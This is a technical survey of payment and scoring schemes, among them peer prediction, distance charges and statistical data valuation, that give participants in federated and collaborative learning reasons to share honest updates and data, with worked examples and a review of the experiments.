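Peer prediction can't detect a label swap that every participant makes. If they all call 1s "7" and 7s "1", their reports agree exactly as often as honest ones would. Kong and Schoenebeck proved in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) that a payer with no prior knowledge of how the labels are distributed can't pay more for honest reports than for every such relabelling. Zheng, Yu and Chen make the same point about a series of multi-task rules in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021).

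A stronger kind of rule makes honesty a dominant strategy and needs few tasks. According to *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), the minimum is 2n tasks for n possible labels, or 20 images for ten digits, provided participants treat each task separately. But *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) notes that the existing rule with this property can't rule out relabelling either.

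The argument for KFCA is that participants who start out honest have no reason to move to the swapped labels, since the first to do so would lose money. That is reasonable if the group does start out honest. A payer that isn't sure it does could label a few scans itself, since a handful of known 7s would reveal a complete swap.

### What the experiments altered

KFCA's most relevant experiment compares its rewards with exact Shapley values on MNIST. Some tests added wrong labels and image noise in small steps. In three others, the ten paired participants trained on unaltered data that was either similar for everyone, different in its mixture of digits (two digits made up 80% of each pair's images) or different in amount (each pair held between 10% and 30% of the data). On average, KFCA's rewards were closer to the Shapley values than Correlated Agreement's, and they took far less time to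 compute.

This is useful if the payer considers the Shapley value the right payment, although the GTG approximation reflected label quality poorly in Pejo and colleagues' tests. Both the experiment and those tests compared participants with each other, so they don't show how much a participant loses by corrupting its data.

The researchers also tested KFCA-QP on circuit-board inspection, using cameras from a production line. Five participants trained a network on 672 images to detect whether a component was correctly installed or missing. The rule gave the one low-quality participant a smaller reward than the other four, whose rewards were similar. The result is encouraging for settings where a shared test set is hard to maintain, but the test had only one low-quality participant and a very small dataset, and the paper doesn't report that rewards changed what any site did.

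The largest experiments fine-tuned language models for general language, finance, medicine and programming. Each of 10 or 20 participants had an equal, similar share of the data and trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a fixed model. Two participants took part in each of ten rounds. KFCA-QP scored the signs of their updates, with these results:

| What the participant sent | Reward |
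|---|---|
| Honest update | About 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Update with every sign reversed | About −0.37 to −0.46 |
| Zeros or random numbers | About 0 |
| Honest values for 75% of parameters, random for the rest | About half of honest pay |
| Its own update from an earlier round | Part of honest pay, less for older updates |

The payments rank in the order the theory predicts, but the amounts don't quite fit. A participant who reverses every sign should lose exactly as much as an honest one earns, so the first two ranges should mirror each other around zero. A participant with 75% honest values should earn 75% of honest pay, but it earned only about half, and the paper doesn't explain why.

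The paper concludes that participants have no rational reason to cheat, since no alternative earned a higher reward than honesty, but this leaves out the cost of training. Resending an old update can be more profitable than honest work even when the reward is much lower. For example, if honest work earns 100 and costs 80, the participant keeps 20, but if an old update earns 30 and costs almost nothing to resend, the participant keeps nearly 30.

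These participants altered their updates, and nobody trained on noisy, mislabelled or incomplete data. The same is true of Lv and colleagues' experiments, in which some participants sent random numbers and others added noise to honest updates. On MNIST, with 20 participants per round, those who sent random numbers received almost no weight in the average when they made up a fifth of the group or less. Their weight rose when they made up half, because many of the peers they were compared with also sent random numbers. On shopping data from the Chinese platform Taobao, they received no weight when they made up 30% of the group or less, but about half an honest participant's weight at 50%. The scheme did not penalise small amounts of noise in either test, which Lv and colleagues consider an advantage because slight noise hardly harms the model.

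Liu and Wei instead altered the reported labels. They trained a weaker and a stronger network on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, scored each using the other as its peer, and changed up to half of the predicted labels. Scores mostly fell as the share of changed labels rose. When they confined the changes to five pairs of easily confused classes, one of their two scores became erratic above a misreporting rate of about 35%. Adding an attacker also made the scores less steady on CIFAR-10, where the honest networks were right only 62% and 77% of the time.

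### Honest participants with unusual data

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* also tests whether non-IID data breaks the categorical condition. The researchers divided MNIST among five participants at five levels of unevenness, from nearly identical mixtures of digits to very different ones. The signs of the updates satisfied the condition for all ten pairs of participants at every level. With AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the condition held for all pairs at every level reported, but the paper gives no result for the most uneven level.

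Even when the condition holds, pay may be low. At the most uneven level on MNIST, an honest participant's score was 0.039, meaning its signs matched a peer's only about 4 percentage points more often than chance. To cover training costs of 50, the payer would have to offer about 1,280 per unit of score. At that rate, participants with similar data and a score of 0.3 would each receive about 385 for the same work. A payer who doesn't know how similar the data is can't easily tell which rate it needs.

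In the extreme case, one participant has only examples of class A and another has only examples of class B. Each participant's model gives the same answer for every input, so the delta matrix becomes zero and both earn nothing. The paper calls this correct behaviour, since neither participant knows anything that could confirm what the other knows. It may be a bad outcome for the payer, because a participant with valuable data that no one else has would earn no more than someone who sends random numbers.

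### Wrong labels confined to one class

Suppose a participant labels all its 7s as 1s and everything else correctly. Under KFCA-D, with ten equally common digits and otherwise perfect models, an honest participant scores 0.9, while one whose model labels every 7 as a 1 scores 0.8 and loses 11% of its pay. A participant whose model never outputs "7" also scores 0.8, whether it deleted its 7s or never had any. The payer can increase the loss by including more 7s in the shared images, and if half are 7s, the loss rises to 38%. The payer has no labels for these images, but it could use the current model to pick out probable 7s.

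Under KFCA-QP the loss could be far smaller. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that this kind of mislabelling mainly affects the parameters connected to the two output neurons involved, here those for 7 and 1. The rest of the participant's update mostly makes the same changes as everyone else's. *FL-Defender* (2022) adds that even within the output layer, the neurons for the other digits make the attack harder to spot.

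For example, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 79,510 parameters for MNIST images, and 202 of them feed the output neurons for 1 and 7. Suppose honest updates agree on 80% of signs, which gives a score of 0.3. If the wrong labels reversed the signs of all 202 and changed nothing else, the score would fall by about 0.0015, or half a percent of the participant's pay. In practice the hidden layer would change too, so the pay cut would be larger, but KFCA's experiments don't measure it. *AntiFLipper* (2025) cites evidence that even a minority of participants with flipped labels can reduce the model's accuracy on the affected classes, and notes that their updates may be of ordinary size.

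The payer could score the parameters for each digit separately, so that 202 reversed signs no longer go unnoticed among 79,510. But an honest participant with no 7s would probably also differ from its peers on the parameters for 7.

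## Charging participants whose updates lie far from the average

A payer without a test set can use peer prediction, which pays participants for agreeing with one another. It can also average all the updates and charge each participant according to how far its update lies from that average. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses this charge for business rivals, who each want a good model for themselves and a bad one for everyone else.

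### Rivals who share an estimate

Their analysis starts with something simpler than a neural network, a single average. Suppose ten shops want to know how much customers in their city spend. Each surveys 100 customers and sends its result to a server, which averages the ten results and sends back the answer. If spending varies with a standard deviation of 10, the expected squared error is 1 for one shop's result and 0.1 for the average of all ten. Each shop's reward is

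reward = average error of the other shops − λ × own error

where λ is how much the shop cares about its own accuracy compared with harming its rivals.

A shop can add random noise to its result before sending it. It knows what it added, so it can remove that noise from the server's answer and lose nothing. A tenth of the noise reaches the answer, so noise with an average square of a² raises the other shops' squared error by a²/100.

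Adding noise can also represent hiding data. If a shop surveys 100 customers but sends the average of only 25, picked at random, the average squared error of its result is 4 instead of 1. For its rivals, this is equivalent to the shop adding noise with an average square of 3 to the full result. The equivalence holds up to an average square of 99, which corresponds to reporting a single customer.

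Rivals can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own surveys. But as long as the noise is finite, the server's answer contains some information, so they still benefit from giving it some weight. More noise therefore hurts them, and every shop gains by adding more. Dorner and colleagues prove that without payments, no Nash equilibrium has a finite amount of manipulation.

If something limits the noise, everyone adds as much as the limit allows. Their formula gives these errors for the ten shops:

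| Largest possible noise | Each shop's squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (everyone honest) | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
| No cooperation | 1.00 |

### How large the charge must be

The server charges each participant C times the squared distance between its update and the average, then divides the money equally among the others. The net payment is

payment by i = C × (squared distance of i − average squared distance of the others)

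If one of the ten shops adds noise of size a, the average moves by 0.1a. The shop ends up 0.9a from the average, so its charge rises by 0.81 × C × a². Each of the other nine ends up 0.1a from the average, so its charge rises by 0.01 × C × a². The noisy shop gets 0.01 × C × a² back as its share of the other shops' charges, so the noise costs it 0.8 × C × a² in total.

Its gain from the damage is 0.01 × a². The charge is therefore large enough if C exceeds 0.01/0.8, or 1/80, however much noise the shop considers adding. For N participants the condition is

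C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)

The charge and the reward must be in the same units. If each unit of the rivals' average error is worth 1,000 to a shop, C must be more than 12.5.

The minimum charge falls from 1/3 for three participants to 1/9,800 for a hundred, whereas a deduction based on the final model's error has to grow with the number of participants. The charge can fall because the payer sees each update directly and a saboteur does less damage in a larger group. No charge works with two participants, because both are always equally far from their average and the net payment is zero.

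If everyone is honest, they all have the same expected distance and an expected net payment of zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that honesty is then a Nash equilibrium. Joining is also better than working alone if the others join honestly and λ is greater than N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.12 for ten shops.

The minimum charge deters sabotage, but it doesn't deter a shop from surveying fewer customers to save money. Suppose a shop surveys only 25 customers and saves 6. Its extra error of 3 raises its net payment by 0.8 × C × 3, ignoring small changes in accuracy, so C must be about 2.5 to offset the saving. That is 200 times the minimum. With C at 2.5, an honest shop's payment typically varies by about 3.3 in either direction if survey results follow a bell curve.

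A shop could do even better by surveying nobody and sending a good guess. Honest results differ from the average by chance, so a guess close to the true value is nearer to the average than most honest results are. If the guess were exactly right, the shop would receive 0.8 × C, or 2 in this example, without surveying anyone. The proof excludes this by assuming that participants know nothing about the true value beyond their own data, which is reasonable for a single survey. In federated learning, however, participants can resend the last average update, much as they can under peer prediction. This will earn them money if the average changes less between rounds than honest updates differ from one another.

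The charge is also a weaker deterrent when participants collude. If two of the ten shops add the same shift to their results, the average moves twice as far and the damage to honest rivals is four times as large, yet each of the two pays less than it would alone. By the same arithmetic, C must exceed 1/15 to deter them, more than five times the minimum for one shop. If five shops add the same shift, all ten end up equally far from the average, apart from chance differences, and no value of C deters them. Dorner and colleagues expect the charge to withstand small coalitions but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that large ones are a problem.

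### Noisier answers instead of fines

If payments aren't possible, the server can instead send a noisier answer to participants whose messages lie far from the average. The original theorem for this version was wrong. Dorner and colleagues found the mistake when they used a language model to try to formalise the paper in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

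The original theorem did not account for a shop that ignores the server's answer and relies entirely on its own survey. Noise in the answer can't hurt this shop, so it can add unlimited noise to its own message and ruin everyone else's estimate without harming itself. The corrected theorem assumes that every participant gives the server's answer a minimum weight. With ten shops and λ = 1, this minimum is about 69% if C is 1/40 and about 8% if C is 1.

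Dorner and colleagues point out that a larger C can reduce the required weight almost to zero. But it also gives honest participants noisier answers, because their results differ from the average too. Under the paper's formulas, an honest shop's error rises from 0.12 when C is 1/40 to 0.55 when C is 1. The version with payments doesn't need the extra assumption.

### Training over many rounds

In gradient descent, participants send the direction in which their data would move the model, and the server takes many small steps. Dorner and colleagues apply the charge in every round and prove that it limits how much noise is worth adding, whatever the other participants do. The limit is inversely proportional to C, so doubling C halves it. Participants may therefore still add some noise, but the model improves about as fast as it would with honest updates.

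This result needs much stronger assumptions than the result for a single average. The model's error must be shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. Participants must draw fresh data from a common source in every round and decide in advance how much noise to add. The proof also assumes they can't push the model in a chosen direction, so it doesn't cover a participant that labels all its 7s as 1s, which would push every update the same way.

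Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, also question the guarantee that the model converges. The proof requires the parameters to stay within a bounded range and almost never reach its edge during training. Dorner's group suggests a way to keep them from the edge, but it makes the range grow with the number of rounds, which eventually conflicts with the requirement that the range be bounded.

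The experiments used neural networks anyway. Dorner and colleagues treated each of the 3,597 writers in FeMNIST as a participant and had a third of them add noise to their updates. Three randomly chosen writers took part in each of 10,650 steps. In a second experiment, the networks classified the sentiment of Twitter posts. The simulations assumed that cheats aimed only to increase the final model's loss, and measured payments in the same units as the loss.

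| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with honest updates | 86% | 68% |
| Damage from noise | Loss rises by 0.042 at noise level 9 | Loss rises by 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| C used to measure honest payments | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Total payment that 90% of honest participants stayed below | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With a large enough C, adding almost no noise was the best choice on both datasets. On FeMNIST, a C of 0.00005 was enough to make noise level 9 unprofitable. The test favoured cheating more than a real decision would, because it credited each cheat with the damage done by about 1,200 writers but charged it only for its own noise. A writer adding noise alone would do far less damage for the same charge.

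The server could also use the median of the updates, which a few extreme values shift less than they shift the average. In another test on FeMNIST, cheats overcame the median's resistance by adding more noise, and charging them for their distance from the median removed the incentive to cheat. In all these tests the noise was added to the updates, and no participant trained on noisy images or wrong labels, so the experiments don't show how far such data would move an update or what its sender would pay.

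### Participants who enlarge their updates

Participants may distort their updates even if they don't want to harm one another. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues consider participants who care only about accuracy on their own data. When the participants' data differs, each has a reason to skew the shared model towards its own.

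One of their examples has four participants and a single parameter. The values that best fit the participants' data are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5 respectively, and the third participant's loss rises three times as steeply as the others'. If everyone submits honest updates, training settles at 1.25. If the first participant triples its updates, training settles at about 0.94. Its own loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third participant's rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

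The remedy is to charge for the length of an update instead of its distance from the average:

payment by i = C × (squared length of i's update − average squared length of the others')

Suppose ten honest updates each have a squared length of 4. A participant that doubles its update raises the update's squared length to 16 and pays 12 × C, which the server divides among the other nine.

The first version of the paper considered only enlarged updates, while the later one also covers added noise. The proof of approximate truthfulness assumes that everyone else is honest. It doesn't rule out very small lies, because the possible benefit is proportional to the size of the change and the charge is proportional to its square. For example, suppose changing an update by a distance d gains at most 0.1 × d and costs at least 5 × d². A change of 0.1 would lose money, since it gains at most 0.01 and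 costs at least 0.05. But a change of 0.01 could gain 0.001 and cost only 0.0005. Changes of up to 0.02 might therefore be profitable, and doubling C would reduce this limit to 0.01.

Chakarov and colleagues also bound the total that each participant pays. The bound rises with the differences between participants' data and, if those stay constant, falls in proportion to the number of participants. The paper sets C in inverse proportion to the dishonesty it allows, so allowing half as much should double the payments that come from differences in data, but the printed bound seems to omit this increase.

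The tests used FeMNIST, Twitter posts and lines from Shakespeare. Each test had three large participants, one of which enlarged its updates. With a large enough C, enlarging updates reduced that participant's utility on FeMNIST and Shakespeare. On Twitter, it brought hardly any benefit even without the charge.

Charging for length also lets participants earn money by sending short updates. In the example with ten participants, one that sends only zeros receives 4 × C. The theory leaves this out because a participant that shrinks its update gives up influence over the model. That matters to a participant that wants the model to suit its data, but not to one that mainly wants the payment. An update trained on wrong labels may also be no longer than an honest one, in which case the participant would pay nothing extra.

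Chen and Wang adapt the idea to networks without a server, in which neighbours exchange models and pay each other. The payment depends on how much each change in a model's parameters differs from the previous change. If a parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4, the two changes are equal and add nothing to the model's total. If it goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.7, the second change is 0.3 larger than the first and adds 0.3² = 0.09. The neighbour with the larger total pays the other C times the difference between their totals.

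They prove that the total gain from enlarging updates or adding noise stays finite however long training lasts, whereas the bound on this gain keeps growing under the two earlier schemes. In tests with five participants in a ring, two of them dishonest, a large enough C made honesty the best choice. Like the others, they exclude participants who only want to do damage, and they acknowledge that such participants might earn money by always sending very small updates.

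### Honest participants with unusual data

A distance charge penalises unusual data as if it were noise. Suppose nine hospitals send similar updates, and a tenth has different patients, so its honest update lies a distance of 5 from theirs. The tenth hospital pays 0.8 × C × 25 = 20 × C, the same amount it would pay on average for adding noise of size 5. It pays this in every round, so its losses don't average out as chance differences would.

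The result that honest participants expect to pay nothing doesn't apply to this hospital, because it assumes that everyone's data comes from the same source, or at least that nobody can tell in advance whether their own data is unusual. A specialist clinic can usually tell. Like the mavericks that Shapley scores may undervalue, it might hold the only examples of a rare disease, but under this scheme it would have to pay for sending updates trained on them.

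Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that charging some honest participants and paying others largely by luck is unfair, especially to individuals, and that people with underrepresented data may stay away. They recommend keeping C as low as possible and using the scheme only for firms with similar data. But deterring participants who save money on data can require a much larger C. C is also hard to choose for a neural network, because the theory doesn't establish how low it can safely be.

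### Noise added for privacy

Honest participants may also add noise on purpose. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to a result that including or removing any one record only slightly changes the probabilities of the possible results. The privacy budget, ε, limits this change, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The noise is inversely proportional to ε, so halving ε doubles the noise and quadruples the distance charge for it.

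The payer can't tell from the update whether someone added noise to protect patients or to damage a rival's model. One solution is for everyone to add an agreed level of noise. Payments for that noise then cancel out on average, and only extra noise costs money. Chakarov and colleagues note that their definition of approximate honesty can allow for such a level.

However, the agreed noise makes payments vary more. In the example with ten shops, honest shops' results have a squared error of 1. If every shop adds privacy noise with an average square of 9, honest shops' payments vary ten times as much, while the expected charge for a given amount of extra noise stays the same. A cheat is then much harder to distinguish from an unlucky honest participant.

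Filters for hostile updates have the same difficulty. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that clipping long updates and adding noise for privacy change the statistics that filters use to recognise an attack. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) notes that noise added before the server combines the updates can make honest and malicious ones harder to tell apart.

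*Giskard* (2026) avoids this by adding noise only after the participants' updates are combined. A secure computation filters and combines the updates without revealing them. In tests on handwritten characters with 24% of participants attacking, this preserved much more accuracy than having each participant add its own noise. A payer might be able to calculate distance charges inside the same computation. The charges would still reveal how unusual each participant's data was, so they might need noise too.

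Other recent schemes pay participants to add less noise. Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *JSAM*, define a participant's utility as

utility = payment − c × ε

where c is how much the participant minds losing privacy. Someone with c = 2 who accepts a budget of 4 has a privacy cost of 8, and gains 2 from a payment of 10. The server decides both how much to pay and how often to select each participant. It favours people who mind less and may exclude those who mind most, since paying them enough would be expensive and their noise would spoil the model. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy by up to 15% over schemes that don't select participants by their privacy concerns. But if the people who care most about privacy also have unusual data, such as patients with a stigmatised disease, the model may lose what only they could supply.

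*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) uses tokens instead of money. The server sets a privacy level, and participants accept it for as long as they value the improvement in the model more than the privacy they lose.

In Xie, Zhang and Yin's *CoSIFL* (2025), participants choose how much noise to add and compete for a reward, which is divided according to the data they contribute and how reliably they report attacks. Xie and colleagues warn that heavy privacy noise distorts the measurements used to set such rewards.

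Paying for less noise also gives participants a reason to lie about how much they add. The formulas in *JSAM* assume that each participant adds the noise that matches the budget it accepted. A participant who accepted a budget of 4 but added the noise for a budget of 1 would collect the full payment and lose only a quarter of the privacy. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier system that uses reputations to identify "rogue" participants who add too much noise. A distance charge could also help, because noise four times as large has an average square sixteen times as large. To avoid charging for unusual data as well, the payer would have to estimate how far the participant's update would have been from the average without noise.

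## Paying by statistical comparison of the submitted data

Comparing participants' data would tell the payer more than comparing their updates, which reflect the data only indirectly. But participants would have to hand the data over, which federated learning is designed to avoid. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser arrangement, "collaborative machine learning", in which a few hospitals or firms may send a trusted intermediary their raw records or totals computed from them. It leaves truthfulness in federated learning itself to future work. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a version for federated learning, but participants submit their datasets there too. The closest real system is probably Google's design in which phones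 upload encrypted data to sealed hardware.

### Comparing two lists of numbers

The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether two lists of numbers could have come from the same source. At every value in either list, it compares the share of each list that lies at or below that value. For lists of n and m numbers,

distance = nm / (n + m)² × sum over all values of (difference between the shares)²

Suppose a participant submits four tumour widths in millimetres, 1, 4, 6 and 7, and the other participants' widths are 2, 3, 5 and 8.

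| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's share at or below it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Others' share at or below it | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 0.25, and multiplying by 16/64 gives a distance of 0.0625. If the participant had invented the widths 6, 7, 9 and 10, the distance would be 0.375.

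Paying participants according to this distance can still reward lying. Suppose they all toss the same coin, with a prior belief equivalent to having seen two heads and two tails. A participant who then tosses three heads expects the others' share of heads to be (2 + 3) / (4 + 3), or about 71%. Adding an invented tail changes the participant's own share from 100% to 75%, which is closer to that estimate.

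Clinton and colleagues remove this temptation by having the payer work out the best estimate from whatever the participant submits. The payer picks one value T at random from the other participants' data and calls the rest of their data Z. Then

loss = (estimated share of Z at or below T − actual share)²

With honest data, the payer's estimate for the coin is the same 71%. With the invented tail it is 5/8, or 62.5%, which the participant expects to be further from the truth. (T itself also carries a little information, which this example leaves out.)

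The payer needs to know the prior to calculate this estimate. If it does, honest submission is an exact Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers any change a participant makes to its own dataset, including inventing, deleting or relabelling examples. Submitting more data honestly also strictly lowers the expected loss, unless the extra examples would give the payer no new information.

Nobody has a convincing prior for photographs or text, so Clinton and colleagues also give a version without one. It uses the plain share of the participant's own list instead of the estimate, and the payer can mix in some of the other participants' data to make that share more reliable. In the tumour example, suppose T is 5, which leaves 2, 3 and 8 in Z. Two-thirds of Z is at or below 5, compared with half of the honest list and none of the invented one. The losses are 0.028 and 0.444. Pay follows from

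payment = (budget / number of participants) × (1 − loss)

With a budget of 1,000 and five participants, a participant earns about 194 for submitting the honest list and 111 for submitting the invented one. No participant can owe money, and total payments never exceed the budget.

Without a prior, honesty is only approximately optimal. When the measurements vary continuously, a lie can lower the expected loss by at most 1/(6n), where n is the number of the participant's examples plus any that the payer mixed in. For 100 examples and no mixing, this limit is 1/600. Withholding half of the examples raises the expected loss by the same amount, so the guarantee does not rule out a lie that lowers the loss as much as submitting those 50 examples would.

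Both amounts come to very little money. If a participant can earn at most 200, it loses 0.33 by withholding 50 of its 100 examples. To make it lose 50, the payer would have to raise the maximum to 30,000. Clinton and colleagues have a separate rule for participants who pay to collect data, but it works only if the buyer values the data highly enough that one more example raises the payment by what that example costs to collect.

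### Invented questions and invented flowers

For text and images, the payer first uses a pretrained neural network to turn each example into a set of numbers, called features. The payer then calculates the loss for each feature separately and averages the losses.

Clinton and colleagues had one participant double its dataset by adding fake data while the others submitted honestly. In the text test, participants held questions about Wikipedia articles, and a small language model generated fake questions in the same style. In the image test, a diffusion model generated fake photographs of flowers from the participant's real ones.

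| Real data held | Loss when honest | Loss with fakes added | Pay lost, if the maximum is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.16 |
| 2,500 questions | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 flower photographs | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.60 |

The loss rose in every case, but under the payment rule the increase lowers pay by only a fraction of one unit. The payer could instead deduct 60,000 times the loss. With 500 questions, the average deduction would be about 18 for an honest participant and 66 for the faker, though some payments could be negative.

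Simpler statistics, such as the ordinary Cramér–von Mises distance and the difference between averages, also penalised these fakes. In simulated coin tosses, however, each of the three simpler statistics rewarded at least one way of adding invented tosses, while the new loss rewarded none.

In the version for federated learning, the server rewards each participant by training its model on some of the others' examples. It uses fewer of them when the participant's loss is high, much as accuracy shaping gives a weaker model to those who contribute less. An honest participant gets, on average, half the benefit of the others' data. If its model would be worth 80 alone and 90 with everyone's data, it can expect 85. The formula also uses the number of examples the participant really has, which the server can't know if participants may hide or invent some.

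### Scoring data by what it predicts

Another way to judge a dataset is to ask how well it predicts data that the participant hasn't seen. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information*, use the score

score = log (probability of the test data given the participant's data / probability of the test data without it)

This is the pointwise mutual information between the two datasets. It is positive if the participant's data made the test data look more likely.

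Suppose the test data is a single yes-or-no diagnosis, and both answers are equally likely before any data is submitted. A participant's honest data implies an 80% chance of "yes", but the participant can change that prediction by altering the data it submits.

| What the participant sends | Predicted chance of "yes" | Score if "yes" | Score if "no" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 80% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 |
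| Half its data | 65% | 0.26 | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| Several copies of its data | 95% | 0.64 | −2.30 | 0.05 |
| Data with the labels swapped | 20% | −0.92 | 0.47 | −0.64 |

Deleting data makes the prediction too cautious, and copying data makes it too confident. Both lower the participant's expected score under the logarithmic rule, because a participant who believes an outcome has an 80% chance gets the highest expected score by predicting 80%. The same argument applies to a whole test set.

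Under Chen and colleagues' score, participants can't expect to gain by deleting examples using only what is already in the dataset. They can gain by removing scans from a scanner that the repair log shows was broken that week, which the payer would want them to do. By contrast, Chen and colleagues warn that test accuracy can favour data chosen to resemble the test set, even when the selection throws away useful information.

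The score requires a Bayesian model, which holds a probability for every possible setting of its parameters instead of one best setting. The probability of an entire test set is hard to compute, but Chen and colleagues found a shortcut. For any one parameter setting η,

score = log [ p(η | D) × p(η | T) / ( p(η) × p(η | D and T) ) ]

where D is the participant's data and T the test data. The payer trains the model on D, on T and on both together, and reads off how probable each result makes η.

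A test of the method used pairs of small image datasets built so that their true mutual information was known. The method's estimates ranked the pairs almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.97, compared with 0.28 to 0.77 for the other methods that worked. But each estimate averaged the score over many pairs, whereas a participant is paid for a single dataset, so the payment reflects all the chance variation in that dataset's score.

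### Making the reward fair as well as truthful

A score based only on one participant's data doesn't reflect what the others have already supplied. Sim and colleagues give an example with three participants. One has 400 examples, another has 300 different ones, and the third has 250 that all duplicate some of the 400. Scored separately, the 250 duplicates get 0.135, slightly more than the 0.131 for the 300 new examples.

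To fix this, they calculate the score for the combined data of every group of participants and pay each participant its Shapley value. The 300 new examples now earn 0.049 and the duplicates 0.042. A participant that adds nothing to any group's score gets nothing, and two that add the same amount to every group's score are paid equally.

Honesty remains optimal because a participant's data affects only the scores of the groups it belongs to. If the others are honest, each of those groups has its highest expected score when this participant is also honest. The proof assumes that everyone accepts the same Bayesian model and prior, that the test data fit that model and stay hidden from participants, and that each participant can submit only one dataset, under one name.

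This improves on the VCG-like payment, whose proof has to assume that honest data gives the best expected accuracy. Sim and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for their score, but only if the model describes the data correctly, which the payer still has to assume.

The score has no upper limit, which is awkward for a payer with a fixed budget. In one test with a capped reward, a participant could earn the maximum by submitting either honest data or three copies of it. Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores removes the need for a cap, but the proof no longer holds.

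### Tests with altered data

Sim and colleagues had one participant alter its data in five ways while the rest stayed honest. The table gives that participant's Shapley reward as a percentage of the reward for honest data, in a synthetic regression task and a blood cell classification task.

| What the participant submitted | Regression, 20 participants | Blood cells, 6 participants |
|---|---|---|
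| Half its data | 68% | 96% |
| Noisy answers (regression) or 5% wrong labels (blood cells) | 71% | 97% |
| Three copies of its data | 100% | 101% |
| Honest data plus invented examples with wrong answers | −36% | 98% |
| Noise in the inputs | 39% | 99% |

The blood-cell results are a weak deterrent, since withholding half its images costs a participant only 4% of its pay.

Copying didn't lower the average reward in either task. In the regression task, the copier's reward varied more than twice as much from run to run, which might deter a cautious participant. In the blood-cell task, copying earned slightly more than honest data. Sim and colleagues explain that the model began with very high uncertainty, so extra confidence helped when its predictions were good. In their tests with three participants, honest submissions earned the most on the synthetic, heart-disease and power-plant datasets,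 but copying again earned slightly more on blood cells.

Small errors in the model did little harm, but larger ones could make dishonesty profitable. When the researchers added a lot of noise to the test answers, a participant could earn more by submitting half its data or noisy data, because cautious predictions lose less when the answers are erratic. When another participant's data contained many errors, copying could be profitable because the copies outweighed the errors.

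A payer without a test set can set aside part of each participant's data and use it to score the others. It must not score participants on their own part, because when Sim and colleagues tried that, a participant could raise its reward by adding invented examples that only its own data predicted. With a quarter of the data set aside and no self-scoring, honest data earned the most in the three tasks they highlight. With half set aside, a participant could earn more in the regression task by copying its data, perhaps because the copies restored the weight of the data that the payer had removed. Invented examples also lowered the honest participants' rewards, since some of these examples ended up in the test data. A business rival might submit them for that reason, even at a loss.

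### Copied data, deleted data and wrong labels

Clinton and colleagues tested only invented data, so a comparison of the two approaches has to rely partly on their formulas.

If a participant submits three copies of every example, the share of its list below any value stays the same. The version without a prior, as run in the experiments, therefore pays the same for copies as for the original. This is no worse than the results for the Bayesian reward, and it removes any reason to copy. If the payer mixes in other participants' data, copies cause a small loss because they crowd that data out. Neither proof covers a participant that obtains someone else's dataset and submits it as its own. Under the Cramér–von Mises loss, this could even be profitable, since the original would be among the data used for comparison.

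Deleting examples at random lowers expected pay under both rules, though only slightly under the Cramér–von Mises rule. Deleting all the 7s should lower pay more, because it would change the distribution of most image features. But a participant that never had any 7s would lose just as much pay, because the theorem assumes that everyone draws data from the same source. Sim and colleagues allow participants' data to differ in ways the model can describe. For example, a hospital with an older scanner can declare that its measurements are noisier. In their test, a participant lowered its score by declaring the wrong noise level.

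The Bayesian reward and the Cramér–von Mises loss differ most in how they handle wrong labels. The Bayesian reward depends directly on whether the labels help predict the test answers. The Cramér–von Mises loss can detect only what the features record, and the flower experiment took its features from the photographs alone. Adding the label as a separate feature wouldn't be enough, because a participant that relabelled 50 of its 7s as 1s and 50 of its 1s as 7s would leave both the images and the label counts unchanged. The payer would need features that combine each image with its label, such as the probability the current model assigns to that label.

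Researchers also disagree about what counts as honest data. Clinton and colleagues treat machine-generated examples as fabrications, but Sim and colleagues count them as honest if they express something the participant knows, for instance that a scan shows the same disease when flipped. They suggest that the payer generate such examples itself, so that participants gain nothing by generating them.

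### What the payer learns about private data

As written, both schemes give the payer every record, but some models need much less. Bayesian linear regression needs only a few kinds of totals from the data, such as the sum of the squared answers and the sum of each input multiplied by the answer. With 50 inputs, a hospital could send about 1,300 totals instead of thousands of patient records. The honesty proof still applies because two datasets with the same totals earn the same reward. However, totals from very few patients could reveal individual values, and a Bayesian neural network has no such short summary.

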